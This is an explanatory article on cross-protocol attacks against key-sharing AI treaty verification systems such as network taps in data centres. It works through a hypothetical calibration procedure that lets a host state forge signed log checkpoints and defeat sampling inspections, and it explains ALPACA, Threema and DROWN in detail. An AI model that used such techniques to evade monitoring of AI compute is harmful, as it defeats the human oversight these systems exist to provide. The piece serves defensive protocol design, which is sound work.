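# Cross-protocol attacks on AI treaty verification systems that reuse keys

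## What the keys in an AI verification system do

A cross-protocol attack uses one cryptographic protocol to break another that shares its keys. In the best-known case, DROWN (2016), researchers decrypted modern web traffic through an obsolete protocol that many servers still accepted under the same key. The weakness may also matter for AI arms control. Several groups of researchers have designed systems that would let rival states check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and many of the designs rely on keys inside chips or monitoring devices at a data centre. No state has announced that it runs such a system, and nobody has published an attack on one, so any account of how a cheating state could exploit a shared key has to be based on the published designs and on attacks on other protocols.

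In an AI verification system, the host state owns the data centres under inspection and may be cheating, while the inspecting state checks its compliance. Much of the literature calls them the prover and the verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put every state in both roles at once, as a mutual treaty between the United States and China would.

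### Key pairs, hashes and signatures

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, and nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. The two main uses of these pairs are encryption and signatures. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In a signature scheme, the holder uses the private key and the message to compute a short string called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

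Strictly, a valid signature proves only that someone or something applied the private key to exactly those bytes. It does not prove that the key's owner wrote them or intended them for the use a reader later makes of them. The glossary in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a signature as proof that the signer was the message's true author, which is accurate enough for its example of a company signing its own software updates. The difference between applying a key and being the author matters little when a person reads a document before signing it, but much more when a machine signs thousands of messages automatically.

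A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits (32 bytes) for the common function SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash or work backwards from a hash to its input. Signature schemes usually hash the message first and apply the private key to the result, so the part of a chip that holds the key often handles only 32 bytes, and nothing in those bytes shows whether the message was a contract or a photograph.

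### Attestation reports

An attestation report is a signed statement by a device about what hardware, firmware or software it is running. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes the usual case, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. While the computer starts, the chip accumulates a measurement (a hash) of each component in a set of registers, so the final values depend on the exact sequence of components loaded. The chip signs those values with a key it holds, and a checker compares them with reference values for the configuration the operator claims to run. The checker normally also sends a fresh random number, a nonce, which the chip includes in what it signs so that the operator can't resend an old report from when the machine was running the claimed configuration.

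The checking side often has a signing key too. In *TrustMee*'s (2026) design, the operator of the checking program signs the result, and a third party decides whether to rely on it.

Proposals for AI chips follow the same pattern. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that each chip generate its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and sign its measurements with the private key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme from the company EQTY in which keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software first loaded, and a temporary session key signs the data and code that arrive later. The session key can also sign a certificate that the workload passed an automated compliance check. At least one published design therefore uses the same key for two purposes, though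 nothing in it suggests that anyone could pass off one kind of signed message as the other.

### Logs and commitments

An append-only log is a record that its keeper can add entries to, but in which nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. It is usually built as a Merkle tree. The keeper hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. A log checkpoint is a signed root, usually with the number of entries, and it commits the keeper to the log's entire contents at that point. Checking that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes. If a keeper signs two different roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove that it kept two versions of the log. To catch this, a second party can countersign each checkpoint it receives and compare it with those others have received.

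A commitment is a value that fixes a piece of data without showing it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes how a state could use commitments to run computations in private and later show, in a jointly overseen data centre, that it has handed over the true data. For this, a commitment must be binding, meaning that whoever made it cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data until it is opened.

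A coin flip between two parties who distrust each other needs commitments that are both binding and hiding. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses such a coin flip to produce random numbers that neither state controls. Each state's device publishes a commitment to a number, then both devices reveal their numbers, and the result combines the two. Binding stops the party that reveals second from changing its number after reading the other's, and hiding stops a party from extracting the other's number before committing to its own.

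The simplest commitment is a plain hash. It is binding, because opening it to other data would require finding two inputs with the same hash. How well it hides the data depends on how hard the data is to guess, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much an inspecting state could guess from hashes of a chatbot's answers. A chatbot often streams its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, inside a standard wrapper, and a model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. A state that received one hash per token could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and look up the answer. Longer sequences are harder to guess, but a chip as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware computes about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to cover every three-token sequence and about a third of four-token sequences. Real text is predictable, and if only 1,000 tokens can plausibly follow each one, the same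 number of hashes covers sequences of up to about seven tokens.

They propose putting at least ten tokens in each wrapper or hashing about 100 network frames together. Unpredictable metadata, such as a timestamp the inspecting state does not know, would also defeat the lookup. The general solution in cryptography is to choose a long random number r, hash it together with the data, publish the hash, and reveal r only when opening the commitment. The data then stays hidden only if r is unpredictable and kept secret.

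Computing a hash does not require a private key, so anyone could have produced a given hash. A signature on the hash ties the commitment to a particular device.

### The example: network taps at a host state's data centre

The running example follows a design in Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published on 23 June 2026. Cankaya is also the first author of the fingerprinting paper. The draft makes worst-case assumptions about both sides, treating each as a government acting together with all its domestic companies. The host wants to break the agreement without getting caught, and the inspecting state wants to steal the host's model weights, code and data.

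The system records everything so that a random sample can be examined later. Network taps, devices that copy traffic off a cable, sit on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The inspecting state relies on these taps, and the host distrusts them. The traffic includes requests and answers mixed with file transfers and other data. A tap divides it into groups of packets and hashes the contents of each group. Only signed hashes leave the site. The tap's logic is fixed and minimal, and it does not interpret the files or conversations that the packets carry. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could be used to smuggle out information. Each state instead notes when a hash arrives.

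The host must be sure that the tap sends out only hashes. A passive glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host a copy of whatever the tap emits, and the host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check the output. It then keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of what each stretch of hashes covers.

Later the inspecting state challenges some of the hashes, and the host must supply the matching data. The data goes into a sealed computing environment inside the host's facility, where each state has a computer it trusts. Those computers hash the data again and compare the result with the challenged hash. They re-run the AI computation, screen it against the treaty's rules and release a verdict only if their results match. A host that cannot supply matching data fails outright. If the data matches but the computation does not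 reproduce the recorded output, the host may have given false information or there may have been a technical fault, so an investigation follows.

Sampling makes this practical. If a fraction p of the records breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, whatever the size of the data centre. By Cankaya's figures, 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the records break the rules, and 3,000 lower the bound to 0.1%.

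The bound holds only for records that came from the tap. In *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account of the draft that Cankaya reviewed before publication, the tap's messages reach the inspecting state through the host, so the signature is needed to distinguish a genuine record from one the host invented. According to the same account, the signature stops either side from forging a record or disowning a genuine one. This is true as long as the tap's key never signs anything else that could pass for a record.

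### The jobs of each key

The example has two private keys. The device key is stored inside the tap at the host's site, and the inspector key belongs to the inspecting state or a treaty body. Cankaya specifies only some of the tasks these keys perform in the example and never proposes using one key for all of them. That reuse is an assumption of the example, but a plausible one, since a single key means one protected store in the device and one public key for both states to register.

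| Key | Job | Who can influence the input | In the draft? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device key | Sign commitments (hashes of traffic) | The host and its users, who generate the traffic | Yes |
| Device key | Sign log checkpoints | The host, through the traffic that fills the log | Only as an open question |
| Device key | Sign attestation reports about the tap | Whoever can load firmware or send the tap a nonce | No, the example adds it |
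| Inspector key | Sign challenges | The inspecting state, choosing among hashes of the host's traffic | The challenges are; the example adds the signature |
| Inspector key | Approve evaluation code | Both states, since both must accept the code | Yes, with signatures from both states |
| Inspector key | Countersign log checkpoints | The host, if checkpoints travel through it | No, the example adds it |

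The checkpoint row is based on Cankaya's question to readers about whether the taps should sign the roots of a kind of Merkle tree, so that the host cannot quietly drop hashes before they reach the inspecting state. Checkpoints would also save computation, because signing one root over many hashes takes far less work than signing each hash. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would produce 200 million hashes a second. The draft leaves open how much traffic each hash and signature should cover. The example includes the attestation report because an inspecting state would plausibly want regular evidence that a tap still runs the agreed logic after months abroad.

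The host operates the machine that uses the device key but, by assumption, cannot read the key. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key, and the draft does not treat hardware keys as a sufficient safeguard on their own. The tap must receive the host's traffic to record anything, so the host can send any payload across the tapped link and get back a signature on its hash.

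The host cannot choose the hash directly, but it can try many payloads on its own computers and send the one whose hash it prefers. At the Bitcoin rate, one chip can make about 2⁶⁹ attempts in a month, enough to set roughly 68 of the 256 bits to chosen values. This estimate is inferred from the fingerprinting paper's benchmark. Longer payloads would slow the search by a factor of ten to a hundred, but that would reduce the number of bits the host can set by only three to seven.

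Attestation gives the host a different kind of influence. If the key sits in one of the host's own AI chips, as in the chip proposals, the host loads the software and therefore controls what the chip measures. If the inspecting state supplies the tap, the host should have no control over its firmware. But if the tap answers any correctly formatted request, the host can send a nonce of its choice and collect a signed report that contains it.

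The host cannot physically reach the inspector key, which is presumably kept in a guarded facility in the inspecting state, but it can influence the key's inputs. It may alter a checkpoint that passes through its hands. The draft requires both states to sign the evaluation code before a computer runs it, so the host must accept the code. The example also lets the host propose revisions, so it can submit its own text for the inspecting state to sign. The host has the least influence over challenges, because the inspecting state picks the hashes at random. To get a particular hash into a signed challenge, the host would have to send the same payload many times until the random sample included that hash.

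## How a shared key lets one protocol break another

When two protocols share a key, a result that the key produces in one may count as valid in the other, which a host may be able to exploit if it can influence what the key signs. That influence alone is not enough for an attack, because good signature schemes withstand attackers who can get signatures on any messages they choose.

### Secure alone, insecure together

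Cryptographers define the security of a protocol A with secret key k using a game that specifies what an attacker may do and what counts as a win. If A is the log kept by the tap in the running example, the attacker may send any traffic through the tap and read every checkpoint, and wins if the inspecting state accepts a checkpoint that the tap never issued. A is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

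Suppose the device also runs a second protocol, B, under the same k. The attacker has the same goal but may also send inputs to B and read its outputs. A is secure alongside B if the attacker's chance of winning is still negligible. Security alongside B implies that A is secure alone, because an attacker can always ignore B.

A proof that protocol A is secure on its own does not show that A stays secure when protocol B uses the same key k. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break A could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. It treats the attacker as a program and describes a procedure that runs this program and answers its queries to A without knowing k. If the attacker can also query B, the procedure must produce B's answers without knowing k, and the original proof does not show how.

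For example, let B be an identification procedure in which the device receives a random 32-byte challenge and signs it with k. B works on its own, since nobody without k can answer a fresh challenge. But if an attacker submits the hash of a false checkpoint as the challenge, the device's signed response is a valid signature on that checkpoint. The attacker then wins the game against A without learning k or breaking the signature scheme.

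A cross-protocol attack needs a secret that both protocols use, a second protocol that the attacker can reach, and an output of the second protocol that is useful in the first. The last condition is easy to overlook because a reviewer of the second protocol will normally check only whether it meets its own goals.

*Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, by Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade, gives a short example. In two published protocols, APG.2 and APG.3, Alice and Bob confirm each other's identity with the help of a trusted server, and each shares a secret key with that server. Alice starts APG.3 by sending a fresh random number and her name. She then expects a message containing her number and Bob's name, encrypted with the key she shares with the server. When Bob starts APG.2, Alice herself produces a message of exactly that form. So the attacker takes the number Alice sent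 in APG.3 and returns it to her as if Bob were starting APG.2. She replies with the encrypted message, the attacker sends it back to her as the answer in APG.3, and she concludes that she is talking to Bob, though neither Bob nor the server took part. Blot and colleagues checked both protocols with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks and proofs. Each protocol passed when checked alone, but Tamarin found the attack on the pair in about a second.

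Other pairs of protocols have the same problem. Cremers (2006), in *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks*, examined 30 protocols from the literature and found that 23 were vulnerable to attacks through another protocol with the same key structure. That figure is hard to interpret because some of the 30 were already weak on their own. The later analysis by Blot and colleagues is more informative here. It lists ten pairs from that study, and in eight of them at least one security property held for each protocol separately but failed for the two together. Both studies assume that people use the same keys in both protocols.

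Protocols often share keys, and *Security in the Presence of Key Reuse* (Patton and Shrimpton, 2019) gives some of the practical reasons. Website operators use the same signing key in several protocols because certificate authorities permit it and certifying a separate key for each would cost more. The Trusted Platform Module supports many attestation protocols with one key, and the flexible interface this requires has had subtle vulnerabilities. Some pairs of schemes stay secure under one key, a property cryptographers call joint security, but proofs of joint security do not cover every way whole protocols can interact. Patton and Shrimpton therefore give the attacker direct access to the interface that applications use to reach the key. They call this assumption very conservative, but it is fairly accurate for a host state that operates the machine containing the key.

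### The chosen protocol attack

In DROWN the second protocol already existed, but an attacker may also be able to write one. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who designs a new protocol around the same key material as the target. The new protocol is very strong when examined alone, but it interacts with the target in a way that damages the target's security. Kelsey admitted in a mailing-list message to having had a hard time finding an existing example, though people at an April 1997 workshop where Kelsey presented the work had supplied several (quoted in Keromytis, 1997, *Re: chosen protocol attack*).

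Anderson (2020), in *Protocols*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, explains the idea with a construction called the Mafia-in-the-middle attack. It assumes that people use one key on their phones to authenticate everything:

1. A coin dealer's customers approve a payment by signing the transaction data. This is the target protocol.
2. Criminals set up a pornography website that asks visitors to prove their age by signing a random challenge. This is the chosen protocol.
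3. When a visitor arrives, the criminals order gold coins from the dealer in the visitor's name.
4. The dealer sends the transaction data for approval, and the website shows it to the visitor as the random challenge.
5. The visitor signs, the website forwards the signature, and the dealer hands over the coins.

The visitor has no reason to be suspicious, because a challenge is supposed to look meaningless. According to Anderson, this kind of weakness got into international standards in the 1990s, when an attacker could run the digital signature and authentication standards back to back.

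*Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, 2002) summarises the 1997 result as showing that, for any cryptographic protocol, one can construct another that interacts with it insecurely, provided the two share some secret information. A protocol that published the secret would be one example, though nobody would agree to run it. Canetti and colleagues accept that the general constructions are not always realistic, but add that Kelsey and colleagues built many realistic examples. The practical danger depends on whether an attacker can get people to adopt a protocol that interacts insecurely with the target.

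Canetti and colleagues also describe an attack, which they credit to Victor Shoup, on a system of monitoring devices similar to the treaty setting. A guard operates a device at each post to show that somebody is there. Each device establishes a session key with a central server. The server then sends random challenges, which the device encrypts with the session key and sends back.

The device and the server exchange public values to agree on a session key. Each then signs the pair of values, encrypts the signature with the new key, and sends it. Suppose a dishonest registered device sits on the line between the server and an honest device. It presents the honest device's public value to the server as its own and passes the server's reply back. The honest device and the server now share a session key, but the server attributes that key to the dishonest device. To complete the exchange, the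 dishonest device must sign the two values and encrypt its signature with the session key, which it does not know. So it poses as the server and sends the signature to the honest device as a challenge. The honest device encrypts the signature with the session key, as it would any challenge, and the dishonest device forwards the result to the server. From then on, the server attributes every answer from the honest device to the dishonest one.

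Strengthening only the first protocol may not be enough. Canetti and colleagues modified another key-exchange protocol so that every message carried a protected hash of the protocol's name, the parties and the message's position in the sequence. No message in that protocol could then pass for another. They still broke it through the same challenge procedure, in a setting where devices answer challenges before the key exchange has finished, because the device would encrypt any string, including one in the strengthened protocol's format. This attack would have failed if both protocols had labelled their messages.

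### A host state that helps write the rules

The website in Anderson's example has to find visitors who will reuse their keys. A host state would have an easier task, because it helps negotiate the protocols that the devices run. Besides inspections, a treaty would need procedures for installing, testing and repairing the devices, and the host could propose any of them. The procedure below is derived from the tap design and the attacks above, and no published treaty design contains one like it.

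Suppose that the tap signs only log checkpoints and that the chip holding its key sees only their 32-byte hashes. The host proposes a monthly calibration in which a technician enters a 32-byte test value, the chip signs it, and the technician checks the signature to confirm that the chip still works. Testing the chip is sensible, and test values often look random.

The host then runs a forbidden workload. On its own computers it builds a false log, in which permitted traffic replaces the forbidden traffic, and hashes the checkpoint for that log. At the next calibration it enters this hash as the test value. The chip signs it, and the host sends the false checkpoint to the inspecting state and withholds the real one. Every later challenge falls on an entry in the false log, and the host has matching data for each entry. Even 3,000 clean checks would give no information about the traffic that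 crossed the link.

The inspecting state's cryptographers would probably object to a procedure that signs whatever a technician types in. If the state received a copy of every test value, it could notice when one reappeared as the hash of a checkpoint. Choosing the test value with a joint coin flip would also stop the attack. The host would have a better chance with a less obvious procedure, or with one introduced after the main protocols have passed review, such as the repair instructions for a replacement chip. Reviewing each procedure separately is not enough, because an attack can combine procedures that share a key. Ten procedures under one key make 45 pairs to check, and an attack could combine more than two.

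### ALPACA and Threema

Researchers still find such interactions in systems that millions of people use. *ALPACA* (Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) describes one in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and also protects e-mail and file transfers. A TLS server identifies itself with a certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to one or more domain names, and organisations often use one certificate for all their subdomains. TLS does not tie the connection to a particular service, so an attacker who controls part of the network can redirect a browser's request for a website to the same organisation's mail or file server, and the browser's checks still succeed. A mail server then interprets the web request as mail commands, and the browser treats the reply as if it came from the website.

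APNIC's *ALPACA attack* (2021) traces one way of exploiting this to Jann Horn, who described it in 2015. The attacker puts a script into the request, a file server repeats part of the request in its reply, and the browser runs the script as if the website had sent it. In realistic scenarios, Brinkmann and colleagues could steal session cookies (the tokens that keep a user logged in) and other private data, or run their own code in the victim's browser. Their internet-wide scans found 1.4 million web servers vulnerable to this confusion, of which 114,000, about 8%, also had an exploitable mail or file server to redirect to. These figures count possible targets, and Paderborn University's *ALPACA Attack*, a summary by the same research team, calls the flaw "very situational" and hard to exploit.

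ALPACA does not require the two servers to share a private key. According to APNIC, the attack goes unnoticed whenever the substitute server's certificate is also valid for the intended server, and two certificates with different keys could meet that condition. Similarly, using separate keys for calibration and logging would not protect a treaty system if the inspecting state's software accepted either key for either kind of message.

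Threema, a Swiss messaging app with more than 10 million users, had a flaw that did depend on reusing one key. In *Three Lessons From Threema* (2023), Paterson, Scarlata and Truong found that each user's long-term key both encrypted messages to other users and logged the user in to Threema's server. In both cases the app combined the user's private key with the other side's public key to get an encryption key. To log in, the app encrypted a fresh temporary public key with that key, and the server accepted the ciphertext as proof of identity.

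The attacker first registered an account using a copy of the server's public key, and did not need the matching private key. Any message a victim sent to this account was encrypted with the same key that the victim used to log in. The attacker then needed a temporary key pair whose public key looked like a text message, with 30 printable characters between two bytes of value 1. Paterson and colleagues found one after about 2⁵⁰ attempts, which took roughly 8,100 core-days. If the victim sent those 30 characters as a message, the app added the first byte itself and then a random amount of padding, which matched the last byte one time in 254. When it matched, the encrypted message was a valid login token.

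With that token, an attacker could log in as the victim indefinitely, see who was writing to the victim and when, and make incoming messages disappear. The attack did not reveal the contents of the messages or the victim's long-term key. Paterson and colleagues tested it only on their own accounts, and Threema has since patched it.

They also describe an earlier flaw that resembles the calibration example more closely. During registration, the server required the app to prove that it held its private key by encrypting a message to a public key, both chosen by the server. Users never saw this step. A malicious server could use it to obtain an encrypted message, such as a false confession, and later deliver it to somebody else as if the user had written it.

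Threema had commissioned two security audits. According to Paterson and colleagues, neither examined the cryptography beyond confirming that the app matched its published description. A match does not rule out a flaw in the description. An attestation report from a tap has the same limit, since the calibration attack would work even if the tap ran exactly the logic both states had agreed on.

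## DROWN: decrypting modern traffic through an obsolete protocol

In the attacks described so far, the attacker got someone to sign or encrypt a message and then used the result in another protocol. In DROWN, the attacker instead gets a server to decrypt a message. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed how to read recorded connections made with TLS 1.2, then the newest version of the protocol. The attacker can use any server that has the same key and still accepts SSLv2, a predecessor of TLS from 1995.

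Researchers broke SSLv2 almost as soon as it appeared, and SSLv3 replaced it in 1996. Many operators left SSLv2 enabled anyway. According to CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers*, security professionals did not regard it as a threat because modern browsers would never choose it. Mail server operators also thought bad encryption was better than none.

### RSA and its padding

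An RSA public key consists of a large number N and an exponent e, and the private key is another exponent, d. To encrypt a message, the sender treats it as a number m smaller than N and computes c = mᵉ mod N, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by N. The owner of the private key recovers the message as m = cᵈ mod N. With a 2048-bit key, N, m and c are each written as 256 bytes.

TLS versions up to 1.2 let a browser start a connection by choosing a random 48-byte secret and sending it to the server encrypted with RSA. Both sides then compute their session keys from this secret and values they exchanged unencrypted. Anyone who records the connection and later decrypts the message containing the secret can read everything else.

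RSA alone would always turn the same message into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper could test guesses by encrypting them. The padding standard that TLS used, PKCS #1 v1.5, prevents this by adding random bytes. Before encrypting, the sender builds a block with this layout:

00 02 | random bytes, none of them zero | 00 | message

With a 2048-bit key, a 48-byte secret leaves room for 205 random bytes of padding. After decrypting, the server checks that the block starts with 00 and 02, looks for the next zero byte and takes everything after it as the message.

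Every valid block starts with the same two bytes, so valid padding also reveals roughly how large the number m is. If B is 2²⁰³², the place value of the second byte, then m is at least 2B and less than 3B.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

In cryptography, an oracle is any system that applies a secret key to inputs an attacker can choose and reveals something about the result. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker can decrypt any message with an oracle that reveals only whether a block has valid padding. Hal Finney checked three web servers for Bleichenbacher and found that two of them revealed this in their error messages.

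The attack works because anyone can multiply an encrypted number without decrypting it. If c = mᵉ, then c × sᵉ = (ms)ᵉ, so c × sᵉ mod N is a correct encryption of ms mod N. The attacker needs only the public key to compute it, and can choose any multiplier s. The server decrypts the altered ciphertext and finds a number that usually looks random. If its padding happens to be valid, the attacker learns that ms mod N lies between 2B and 3B. Taking the remainder means subtracting N some whole number of times, say r times, so

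2B + rN ≤ ms < 3B + rN

and dividing by s gives

(2B + rN)/s ≤ m < (3B + rN)/s.

This interval is B/s wide, so a larger s gives a more precise answer. The attacker does not know r at first, so they must keep every interval that is still possible.

A toy version shows how quickly the intervals shrink. Suppose N is 1,000, padding is valid for numbers from 200 to 299, and the secret m is 237. The attacker tries s = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The first yes comes at s = 18, because 18 × 237 = 4,266, which leaves a remainder of 266 when divided by 1,000. The formula then narrows m to 234–238 (if r is 4) or 289–294 (if r is 5). The next yes, at s = 22, narrows m to 237–240 or 282–286. Only 237 and 238 fit both answers. The yes at s = 35 rules out 238, so the attacker finds the secret after 34 questions.

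With real keys, one interval normally remains after a few yes answers. The attacker then roughly doubles s each time, and every further yes answer halves the interval until it contains a single number. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack takes about a million queries for a 1024-bit key, and his tests took between 300,000 and 2 million.

A newer padding standard, OAEP, was designed to resist the attack, but the designers of TLS kept the old one, as Böck, Somorovsky and Young recount in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018). As a countermeasure, they required a server that finds bad padding to generate a random secret and continue as if it had decrypted that, without reporting the error. To finish the connection, the client has to prove that it knows the session keys. An attacker who has sent an altered ciphertext does not know them whether or not the padding was valid,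 so the connection fails in the same way in both cases.

### How SSLv2 turned the countermeasure into an oracle

A TLS server that uses RSA key exchange waits for the client to prove that it knows the new keys before sending anything encrypted with them. In SSLv2, the client's opening message contains a random challenge, and the server returns that challenge encrypted with a session key as soon as it receives the encrypted key, without waiting for such proof. Aviram and colleagues saw this behaviour in every implementation they examined.

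The reply is dangerous because SSLv2 also supported "export" ciphers, which were deliberately weakened to comply with government restrictions on exporting cryptography. With these, the client sends 11 bytes of the 16-byte master key unencrypted and encrypts only the other five with RSA. Five bytes have 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Aviram and colleagues got a graphics card to test 515 million a second, fast enough for one card to try them all in 36 minutes.

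To find out whether a ciphertext has valid padding, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Send the ciphertext to the SSLv2 server as an encrypted export key, together with 11 open bytes, and keep the server's reply.
2. Try all 2⁴⁰ values for the missing five bytes until one of them decrypts the reply to the challenge.
3. Connect again and send the same ciphertext.
4. Check whether the same five bytes also explain the new reply.

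If the five key bytes are the same in both connections, they came from the ciphertext, so its padding was valid. If they differ, the padding was bad, and the server followed the countermeasure against Bleichenbacher's attack by generating a new random key for each connection. The countermeasure therefore reveals to the attacker whether the padding was valid.

This oracle is stricter than Bleichenbacher's because it gives a positive result only if the message inside the block is exactly five bytes long. An oracle that strict would normally require about 12 million queries, but a positive result also reveals the five bytes, which Aviram and colleagues used to cut the number to about 20,000.

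### Making a TLS message fit SSLv2

A recorded TLS message contains a 48-byte secret, but the SSLv2 server accepts only five bytes, so the attacker has to multiply the encrypted block into one that decrypts to 00 02, 248 nonzero bytes, a zero, and any five bytes. A random multiplier does this about once in 34 million tries.

Fractions work far better. Suppose that the attacker multiplies by u/t = 7/8. If m happens to be divisible by 8, the result is exactly seven eighths of m, which is close enough to m that it will probably still start with 00 02. (Modular arithmetic has no fractions, so the attacker multiplies by 7 and by the number that acts as 1/8, meaning that 8 times this number leaves remainder 1.) If m is not divisible by 8, the result looks random and the attempt almost certainly fails. Success therefore depends on four conditions:

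| Condition | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| m is divisible by 8 | 1/8 |
| The result still starts with 00 02 | 0.71 |
| None of the padding bytes is zero | 0.37 |
| The next byte is zero | 1/256 |

Multiplied together, these give one success in 7,774 tries, more than 4,000 times better than a random multiplier.

The attacker cannot see which recorded messages will work and has to test many of them. Trying several fractions on each message reduces the number of recordings needed, usually at the price of more computation. Aviram and colleagues give the expected costs of decrypting one message under several settings, including these:

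| Fractions tried per message | Recorded handshakes | SSLv2 connections | Keys to test (in 10¹⁵) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12,743 | 50,421 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4,036 | 41,081 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1,055 | 46,042 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 906 | 39,437 | 5.4 |

The setting with a single fraction needs more than the 7,774 recordings above, and its figures are consistent with the fraction 16/15. That fraction succeeds less often than 7/8, but its results always end in four zero bits, which makes each key search 16 times shorter. DROWN is usually said to need 1,000 recorded handshakes, 40,000 connections and 2⁵⁰ trial decryptions, which are rounded figures from across these settings.

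### Decrypting the message

After the first yes, the attacker knows eight of the block's 256 bytes: the first two, the last five and the zero before those five. Multiplying the block by the modular inverse of 2⁴⁰ gives a new number whose leading bytes the attacker can calculate from the known ones. The attacker then searches for a multiplier that gives this number valid padding again, which takes about 680 queries, and repeats the procedure once. This narrows the interval containing m enough for Bleichenbacher's method to recover m.

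This last stage needs about 20,000 connections but very little computation. The attacker already knows how the block ends and can work out how each multiple of it will end. So before sending a query, the attacker knows which five-byte key the server will use if the padding is valid, and has to test one key instead of 2⁴⁰. Once only one value of m remains, the attacker undoes the multiplications to recover the original 48-byte secret.

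Aviram and colleagues ran the key search in just under 18 hours on 40 graphics cards worth about $18,000. The search took less than 8 hours on 200 machines rented from Amazon and cost $440. For that price, the attacker can read about one in every 1,000 recorded connections but cannot choose which. One is often enough, since it may contain a password or a cookie that opens the user's account.

The victim's browser makes an ordinary TLS connection. Only the attacker connects over SSLv2, perhaps months later and to a different machine. The attacker never learns the private key and needs a server to apply it to each message, so the attack stops working once every server with that key stops accepting SSLv2. Until then, connections recorded long ago remain at risk.

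### The faster version

OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software, had a bug that made the key search unnecessary. Servers should accept unencrypted key bytes only with export ciphers, but affected versions also accepted them with full-strength ciphers and let them displace the secret bytes of the key. An attacker who sent 15 unencrypted bytes for a 16-byte key left only one secret byte, which took at most 256 tries to find. Sending 14 unencrypted bytes then let the attacker find the next secret byte the same way, and so on. The attacker could also replace the whole key with known bytes. The server's reply then used that key if the padding was valid and a random key if it was not, so one connection and one trial decryption were enough to check the padding.

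With this bug, Aviram and colleagues could decrypt a message in under a minute on a single processor core, fast enough to attack a live connection. The attacker poses as the server and tells the browser to use RSA key exchange, even if the real server prefers a better method. The attacker then decrypts the secret before the browser times out. This live attack takes about 27,000 connections to the server and succeeds on about one in 100 of the connections it targets. The bug was in OpenSSL from at least 1998 until March 2015, when a patch for an unrelated problem removed it by accident. A year later, 26% of HTTPS servers were still exposed to the faster attack.

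Another OpenSSL bug had left SSLv2 usable on servers whose operators thought they had turned it off. In 2010 the developers removed the SSLv2 ciphers from the default list but left the protocol's code in place. A client could still pick one of those ciphers without the server offering it, and the server would accept it, so the server would have seemed safe to anyone who checked its configuration.

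### Why 17% became 33%

In early 2016 Aviram and colleagues scanned the whole internet and found about 35 million HTTPS servers. About 6 million (17%) accepted SSLv2, but 11.4 million (33%) were vulnerable. The other 5.5 million vulnerable servers did not accept SSLv2 but shared a key with a machine that did.

The other machine was often a mail server. 28% of servers on the standard port for passing mail between servers accepted SSLv2, because mail is sent unencrypted if the two sides cannot agree on an encryption method, so operators allowed as many methods as possible. Organisations reused keys to simplify load balancing or the use of encryption hardware, and some administrators may not have understood what the key in a certificate does. After the earlier Heartbleed flaw exposed private keys, many operators obtained new certificates for the same compromised keys.

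With the faster attack, an attacker could impersonate a server whose own key was safe if one of the server's domain names also appeared on a certificate with an exposed key. ALPACA later exploited the same weakness. Among servers with browser-trusted certificates, this name sharing raised the proportion open to impersonation from 14% to 22%.

### Bleichenbacher oracles since 2016

OpenSSL responded by making it impossible to configure a server vulnerable to DROWN. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, has no RSA key exchange. But most servers continued to support TLS 1.2 alongside it, and researchers kept finding new padding oracles in the older version.

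The countermeasure requires the server to behave identically whether the padding is good or bad, which is difficult to get right. Böck and colleagues tested the million most popular websites in 2017 and found 2.8% of them vulnerable, including 27 of the top 100. Some servers sent different error codes for good and bad padding. Others sent one error message in one case and two in the other, or left the connection hanging. Facebook fixed its servers within a week, but the researchers then found they could still detect the difference by withholding the client's last messages.

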